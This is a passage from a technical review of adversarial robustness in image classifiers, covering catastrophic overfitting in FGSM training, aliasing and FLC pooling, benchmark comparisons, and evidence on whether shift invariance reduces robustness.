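Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose that catastrophic overfitting is a shortcut. A network can classify ordinary pictures using features that are easy to learn but also easy for an attacker to change. To withstand attacks, it has to combine them with more complex features. By making FGSM's attacks ineffective, the network can avoid this harder task and return to the easy features.

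They tested the idea by planting an easy feature in the CIFAR-10 pictures. Each class received its own pattern of +1 and −1 values, and every picture x with label y became

x + β · v(y),

where v(y) is the pattern for that class and β is its strength. With attacks limited to ε, the result depended on how β compared with ε:

- If β was much smaller than ε, the attacker could reverse the pattern, and the network ignored it.
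- If β was much larger, the attacker could not remove the pattern, and the network could safely rely on it alone.
- If the two were similar, the pattern was useful but not safe on its own, and FGSM training collapsed.

The third result occurred at limits of 4/255 and 6/255, where FGSM training on the original pictures was stable. To find out what the network had learned, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested it on pictures whose patterns had been swapped between classes. The network used both the pattern and the original picture before the collapse, but relied almost entirely on the pattern afterwards.

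They also tracked the curvature of the loss, which determines how badly FGSM's straight-line assumption fails. Curvature rose early in both FGSM and PGD training, then levelled off with PGD but climbed sharply with FGSM, ending about 100 times higher. They also made a version of the data without the part of each original picture that overlapped with the planted patterns, so the network no longer had to combine the two. With this data, curvature stayed low and no run collapsed.

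Coarse patterns caused collapses in the main experiments, so a collapse doesn't have to start with fine detail. Random patterns caused collapses too. These experiments show that easy features can cause catastrophic overfitting, but not that they cause every case. The evidence that they cause it on unmodified CIFAR-10 is that curvature followed a similar course there.

### Removing fine detail from the training pictures

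The two explanations overlap, because some easy features may consist of fine detail. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 images and trained a network with its usual downsampling. With FGSM training at 8/255, removing these frequencies lowered accuracy without an attack from 85.6% to 81.1%. The table gives accuracy under PGD, in percent.

| Limit | Training pictures | After FGSM training | After PGD training |
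|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Original | 0.0 | 50.6 |
| 8/255 | Filtered | 47.0 | 49.7 |
| 16/255 | Original | 0.0 | 29.2 |
| 16/255 | Filtered | 0.0 | 28.4 |

At a perturbation limit of 8/255, removing only a few of the highest frequencies prevented the collapse. At 16/255, no cutoff prevented it. PGD training still worked at that limit, so robust solutions existed, but FGSM training did not reach them.

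FLC pooling behaved the same way when Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested it with their own training procedure. It reached 45.9% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, which independently confirms Grabinski and colleagues' main result. At 16/255 its accuracy was 0.0%, so alias-free pooling is not enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting in general.

Training on filtered pictures remained stable at 8/255, which also weakens the case for aliasing as the main cause. The filter acted on the pictures before training, so an attack could still add fine detail, and the network's strided layers could still alias it. But filtered pictures have less detail of their own to alias, so the test doesn't fully separate the explanations. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that fine detail can contribute to a collapse but that the features responsible are more varied. They still consider alias-free downsampling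 a promising direction.

### Other accounts of the collapse

Pan's explanation is that the network doesn't recover because undoing the weight changes from the collapse would do little to lower the training loss. Moving the weights in a straight line from their running average to their values after the collapse changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness. The explanation doesn't identify which features or layers make the network vulnerable.

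*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network almost completely forgets features shared between classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. Neither account rules out a contribution from aliasing.

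### Remedies that leave the pooling unchanged

Most remedies change the training attack or the loss. Wong and colleagues start FGSM from a randomly perturbed picture, which helps, but training can still collapse at larger perturbation limits. N-FGSM uses stronger noise and doesn't clip the final perturbation back to the limit. GradAlign penalizes differences in direction between the loss gradients at two nearby points, which keeps the loss closer to linear. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that N-FGSM and GradAlign could also prevent the collapses caused by planted patterns, though sometimes only at stronger settings.

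Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty training methods using the same procedure. These are some of the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three runs:

| Training method | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Training time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.17 | 37.28 | 1,996 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66 | 43.09 | 1,902 |
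| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.39 | 47.99 | 5,612 |
| PGD | 85.35 | 44.33 | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36 | 50.49 | 7,027 |

Plain FGSM did far better in Pan and Yao's experiment than in Grabinski and colleagues', and about as well as the latter's PreAct-ResNet-18 with FLC pooling. One likely reason is that Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best under PGD on a separate set of pictures, which can select a version from before the collapse. They also used weight averaging. The networks and training procedures differ, so the results can't be ranked exactly, but choosing when to stop training may provide much of the benefit attributed to FLC pooling.

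N-FGSM reached nearly 48% without taking longer than plain FGSM, while GradAlign took almost three times as long for a similar result. Noise isn't essential either, since the method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) changed only the attack step and reached 46.77% in the same benchmark, taking 1.02 times as long as plain FGSM.

Pan added a safeguard to another single-step method, which had collapsed in half of its runs. When accuracy under PGD drops by more than 8 points, the program replaces the current weights with their running average. With the safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and average AutoAttack accuracy was 50.45%, almost the same as for PGD training with weight averaging. The safeguard can't prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the running average also loses its robustness.

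Grabinski and colleagues compared FLC pooling with random-start FGSM and GradAlign under an attack that needs no gradients. Accuracy was 81.40% for FLC pooling, 80.25% for random-start FGSM and 76.78% for GradAlign. But the attack's perturbation limit was only 1/255, and all three networks lost just over 3 points compared with their accuracy on unaltered pictures, so the ranking mostly reflects differences in that accuracy. Pan and Yao's benchmark includes no alternative pooling methods, so it doesn't show whether FLC pooling would improve a training method such as N-FGSM.

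### Robustness since 2022

The best robust networks now score far higher than all of these. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the highest AutoAttack accuracies on RobustBench as 75.28% for CIFAR-10 and 44.78% for CIFAR-100, both at 8/255, and 62.12% for ImageNet at 4/255. The newest entry dates from 2024. FLC pooling's 2022 results were 36.69% for CIFAR-10, 15.40% for CIFAR-100 and 27.29% for ImageNet.

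This progress provides little evidence about pooling. Pan and Yao note that the leading networks differ in architecture and training, and that many use hundreds of millions of generated images. The three highest results also use *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that modifies a network's features after training.

Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Bunzel estimates that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in the 8/255 category are on average 7.6 points less accurate than conventionally trained networks with the same or a similar architecture. With FLC pooling, Grabinski and colleagues' PreAct-ResNet-18 was about 10 points less accurate after FGSM training (84.81%) than after conventional training (94.66%).

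## Whether shift invariance lowers adversarial robustness

Anti-aliasing makes networks less sensitive to shifts. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, argue that this reduced sensitivity can make networks easier to attack. They prove it for linear classifiers, and their tests on small networks mostly support it. Their comparisons of larger networks are weaker evidence, and later studies disagree even about the direction of the effect.

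### The margin theorem

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. It then compares the sum, called the score, with a threshold T. Suppose it has to give every circular shift of a picture the same class. For a row x of d values and weights w, the average score over all d shifts is

(1/d) · (Σ wᵢ) · (Σ xⱼ),

because each weight meets each value exactly once. If D(x) stands for Σ xⱼ / √d, which is the average value multiplied by √d, the average score is D(w) · D(x).

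Let a and b be pictures from the two classes. If all shifts of a score below T and all shifts of b score above it, the same is true of their average scores, so

D(w) · D(a) < T < D(w) · D(b).

This is impossible if D(a) equals D(b). A shift-invariant linear classifier therefore can't separate two pictures with the same average brightness, whatever they show.

The margin is the gap between the highest score in one class and the lowest in the other, with weights scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Choose signs so that D(w) is positive. The highest score among the shifts of a is at least their average, and the lowest among the shifts of b is at most theirs. The margin is therefore at most

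D(w) · (D(b) − D(a)) ≤ D(b) − D(a).

The second step holds because D(w) is at most 1, and equals 1 only when all the weights are equal. Equal weights attain the bound, so the best classifier of this kind compares average brightness. When each class contains several pictures, the margin depends on the two pictures from opposite classes whose average brightness is closest.

### One dot on a grey background

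Singla and colleagues apply this to two classes with one image each, a white dot on grey and a black dot on grey. Grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1. Without shift invariance, a classifier can put all its weight on the dot's pixel. The two images then score 1 and −1, so the margin is 2, and an attacker has to erase the dot to reach the decision boundary.

With shift invariance, D is 1/√d for the white dot and −1/√d for the black one, and the margin falls to 2/√d, which is 0.07 for a 28 × 28 pixel picture and 0.009 for a 224 × 224 one. The attacker can change the classification from "white dot" to "black dot" by darkening every pixel by slightly more than 1/d, which makes the sum negative. In the smaller picture, that is about a sixth of a colour step per pixel.

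Trained networks behaved much as the theorem predicts. A fully connected network needed a perturbation of L2 size close to 1, while a shift-invariant convolutional network needed only about 1/√d.

A shift-invariant classifier can avoid this weakness, however. A nonlinear classifier that compared the largest value in the picture with the largest value in its negative would be exactly shift invariant. To fool it, an attacker would need an L2 change of about 0.71 at any picture size, such as halving the white dot and adding a half-strength black dot elsewhere. The weakness therefore depends on which shift-invariant classifier training finds.

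### The extension to very wide networks

Singla and colleagues also prove that some nonlinear networks learn the fragile solution. They use the known result that training a network with infinitely many units or feature maps on squared error is equivalent to kernel regression. Kernel regression classifies a new picture by its similarity to the training pictures, and the network's architecture determines how that similarity is measured.

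The proof assumes two layers, no bias terms (constants added before the activation) and a training set of two pictures, x and its negative −x. The convolutional network must also use circular convolutions and global average pooling, and x must have a nonzero average.

For a new picture z, the fully connected network compares z's similarity to x with z's similarity to −x. The nonlinear parts of the two similarities cancel, leaving 2 z·x, so the network uses the whole pattern. The convolutional network averages the same comparison over every pair of patches from the two pictures, which gives a result proportional to (Σ zᵢ) · (Σ xⱼ). This depends only on the pictures' average brightness. The cancellation requires two exactly opposite pictures, so the proof doesn't cover ordinary training sets.

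### Experiments on small networks

Singla and colleagues next trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images. The fully connected networks had one to three hidden layers. The convolutional networks had one convolutional layer with stride 1, circular padding and global average pooling, which made them exactly shift invariant. The fully connected networks predicted the same class after a random shift only 16% to 21% of the time.

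The fully connected and convolutional networks were similarly accurate on unaltered pictures, but the fully connected ones were more accurate under a ten-step PGD attack, especially with large perturbations. Grabinski's results on handwritten digits only partly match this, because her fully connected network was less robust than a convolutional one under very small perturbations.

Another experiment varied shift invariance within one network design. The network had 1,000 kernels, each the size of an MNIST image (28 × 28). Without padding, each kernel fits in only one position, so the network is effectively fully connected. Circular padding lets the kernels slide, and the network averages over more positions. Consistency stayed between 15% and 22% with up to 12 pixels of padding, then rose to 30% at 16 pixels, 38% at 20, 71% at 24 and 98% at 28. The more invariant networks were less robust.

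This is the best controlled of their experiments, because the number of weights stays the same. But padding also increases the number of positions in the average from one to about 800, so the experiment can't separate the effect of invariance in general from the effect of achieving it by averaging. The dot example suggests that this distinction matters, because the robust invariant classifier there takes a maximum instead of an average.

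### AlexNet, ResNets and transformers

The same pattern appeared in larger networks, where lower consistency under shifts went with greater adversarial robustness. On ImageNet, AlexNet had a consistency of 78%, compared with over 85% for the other convolutional networks, and its accuracy fell more slowly as attacks grew stronger. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet and a fully connected network, with consistencies of 35% and 29%, were more robust than ResNets with consistencies above 75%. Two vision transformers with consistencies of 78% and 84% were more robust than two ResNets at 87% and 88%.

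These networks differ in much more than their shift invariance. AlexNet has fewer layers than a ResNet, a larger first stride and fully connected layers at the end. It is also much less accurate on unaltered pictures. Singla and colleagues ruled out batch normalisation as an alternative explanation by showing that AlexNet was also more robust than VGG networks without batch normalisation. But they attacked these networks with only ten steps of PGD from a single random start, a weak attack by present standards.

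*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) made a fairer comparison between the transformer DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 of similar size. Both were about 77% accurate on ImageNet. Under AutoAttack with an L-infinity limit of 0.001, about a quarter of a colour step, the transformer kept 22.1% accuracy and the ResNet 17.8%, but at a limit of 4/255 both fell to zero.

Adversarial training removed even this small advantage once both networks used the same activation. These are the accuracies on ImageNet, in percent:

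| Network | Activation | No attack | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50 | 35.50 |

Changing the activation function raised the ResNet's robustness by 9 points without changing where it subsamples. Bai and colleagues did not measure shift invariance, and adversarial training could hide an effect that exists in models trained without it. Still, their results make the comparison with transformers poor evidence that shift invariance lowers adversarial robustness.

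### Data on which the invariant network is more robust

Singla and colleagues suggest that invariance may reduce robustness by making the training data more complex. Training an invariant network is like training on every shifted copy of each picture, and these copies can vary in many more directions than the originals.

They tested this on two artificial datasets of signals with 2,000 values each. In the first, each class consisted of random signals at right angles to one another, and the shifts of even one such signal can span all 2,000 dimensions. In the second, one class contained waves with an odd number of cycles, and the other contained waves with an even number. Shifting a wave only changes the mixture of its sine and cosine, both already in the data, so the shifts add no new dimensions. The table gives the average L2 size of a successful perturbation, and larger numbers mean more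 robustness.

| Data | Network | 50 signals per class | 100 signals per class | 200 signals per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random signals | Fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random signals | Convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves | Fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves | Convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

On the waves, the convolutional network was two to three times as robust as the fully connected one. It also separated the classes, which the margin theorem rules out for a shift-invariant linear classifier because every wave has an average of zero. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to what a nonlinear network can do.

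A further test suggests that the margin between classes matters more than the number of dimensions. Singla and colleagues widened the margin by giving all the signals in a class a common component and increasing its strength from 0 to 0.3. With 200 signals per class, the perturbation needed to fool a fully connected network rose from 0.060 to 0.170. At a strength of 0.3, the number of signals made little difference.

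### Evidence for a trade-off

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, in *Can we have it all?* (2021), varied the training rather than the architecture. When they trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with increasingly large random rotations, shifts or both, its predictions became more stable under these transformations but less stable under PGD attacks. Adversarial training with larger perturbations, in turn, made networks more sensitive to rotations and shifts.

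This is stronger evidence of a trade-off than the comparison of AlexNet with ResNets, but training on shifted pictures also makes the task harder. The largest shifts moved the picture by half its width in each direction and filled the gap with black, which could leave only a quarter of the picture visible.

Some of the trade-off also depends on how the training proceeds. Kamath and colleagues combined adversarial training with random rotations of up to 180 degrees, and tried increasing both gradually. All figures are accuracies in percent:

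| Training | No attack | PGD, 8/255 | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 80.1 | 44.9 | 33.1 |
| Adversarial, with rotations | 54.6 | 32.8 | 53.7 |
| Rotations first, then both increased gradually | 66.6 | 37.2 | 63.0 |

The gradual method did better than the simple combination on all three measures. Rotations lowered accuracy under attack, but they lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by at least as large a proportion. In all three networks, accuracy under attack was between 56% and 60% of accuracy on unaltered pictures.

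Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off for an artificial task. One feature matches the correct label with probability p and stays in place when the rest of the input shifts. Many weaker features carry more information together, but an attacker can reverse them all. (The *Supplementary Material* allows changes of up to 4/√d per feature, twice the average strength of a weak one.) If accuracy on shifted inputs is at least 1 − η, accuracy under attack is at most

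1 − (1 − p)(1 − η)/p.

The severity depends on p. With 99% accuracy on shifted inputs, the limit is 1% when p is 0.5 but about 95% when p is 0.95. The proof therefore shows that a severe conflict is possible, but it doesn't show that photographs create one.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that a similar conflict exists for a task in which the reliable feature is the one that moves. A classifier that relies on this feature withstands small changes to pixel values, but an attacker can hide the feature by moving it. Ignoring every position the feature could occupy protects the classifier from such movement but forces it to depend on weak features. The attacker in this paper chooses the worst shift, whereas Kamath and colleagues study random shifts.

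### Evidence against a trade-off

Saha and Gokhale (2024), in *Improving Shift Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks with Translation Invariant Polyphase Sampling*, cite Singla and colleagues but report the opposite pattern. Their pooling layer, TIPS, splits a feature map into its possible subsamplings and sums them with learned weights. They add training objectives that discourage weights that are nearly equal or concentrated on one subsampling, and that train the network to undo shifts.

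In a comparison of ResNet-34 networks with different pooling layers, the more shift-invariant networks were generally also more robust to FGSM and PGD attacks, and those with TIPS did best. The networks otherwise shared the same architecture, which makes this a closer comparison than AlexNet against a ResNet. However, the attacks did not include AutoAttack, and TIPS changes more than shift invariance. It also improves ordinary accuracy, for instance from 91.4% to 95.8% in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With a stride of 2, TIPS adds four subsamplings together, which is equivalent to applying a 2 × 2 filter before subsampling, so it can also remove fine detail.

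In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) also found a benefit from equivariance to rotations and changes of scale. Adding layers with this property to convolutional networks improved accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. Kamath and colleagues found that robustness fell in rotation-equivariant networks too, but they trained theirs on increasingly large rotations, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

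The theory in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* is less convincing than its experiments. The paper proves that an equivariant network's gradient has the same size for a picture and its rotated copies. This makes the network about equally sensitive to small perturbations however the picture is rotated, but that sensitivity could still be high.

Networks can be vulnerable to adversarial examples without being shift invariant. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that adversarial perturbations exist in convolutional ReLU networks with random weights, at any fixed depth and without restrictions on width. Daniely and Shacham had already proved a similar result for random fully connected networks whose layers become narrower. These proofs concern untrained networks, so they don't show whether convolutional or fully connected networks are more robust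 after training.

### How anti-aliasing can have opposing effects

Anti-aliasing increases shift invariance and removes fine detail, and these changes can affect robustness in opposite directions. The perturbation in the dot example is a uniform change in brightness, which has zero frequency. A low-pass filter passes it at full strength, so anti-aliasing does not protect against it. Perturbations that rely on aliasing have high frequencies, and the same filter weakens or removes them.

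Experiments on anti-aliasing usually measure the combined effect of filtering and greater shift invariance. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba found that reducing aliasing made classifiers more robust even without adversarial training. In Grabinski and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, FLC pooling raised shift consistency and slightly improved accuracy under attack. Greater invariance therefore didn't cause a net loss of robustness in that network, but it may have offset some of the benefit of filtering.

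Adaptive polyphase sampling could better separate the effect of invariance from that of filtering, because it makes a network invariant to whole-pixel circular shifts without filtering out fine detail. If invariance itself is harmful, such a network should be less robust under AutoAttack than an equally accurate one with ordinary subsampling.
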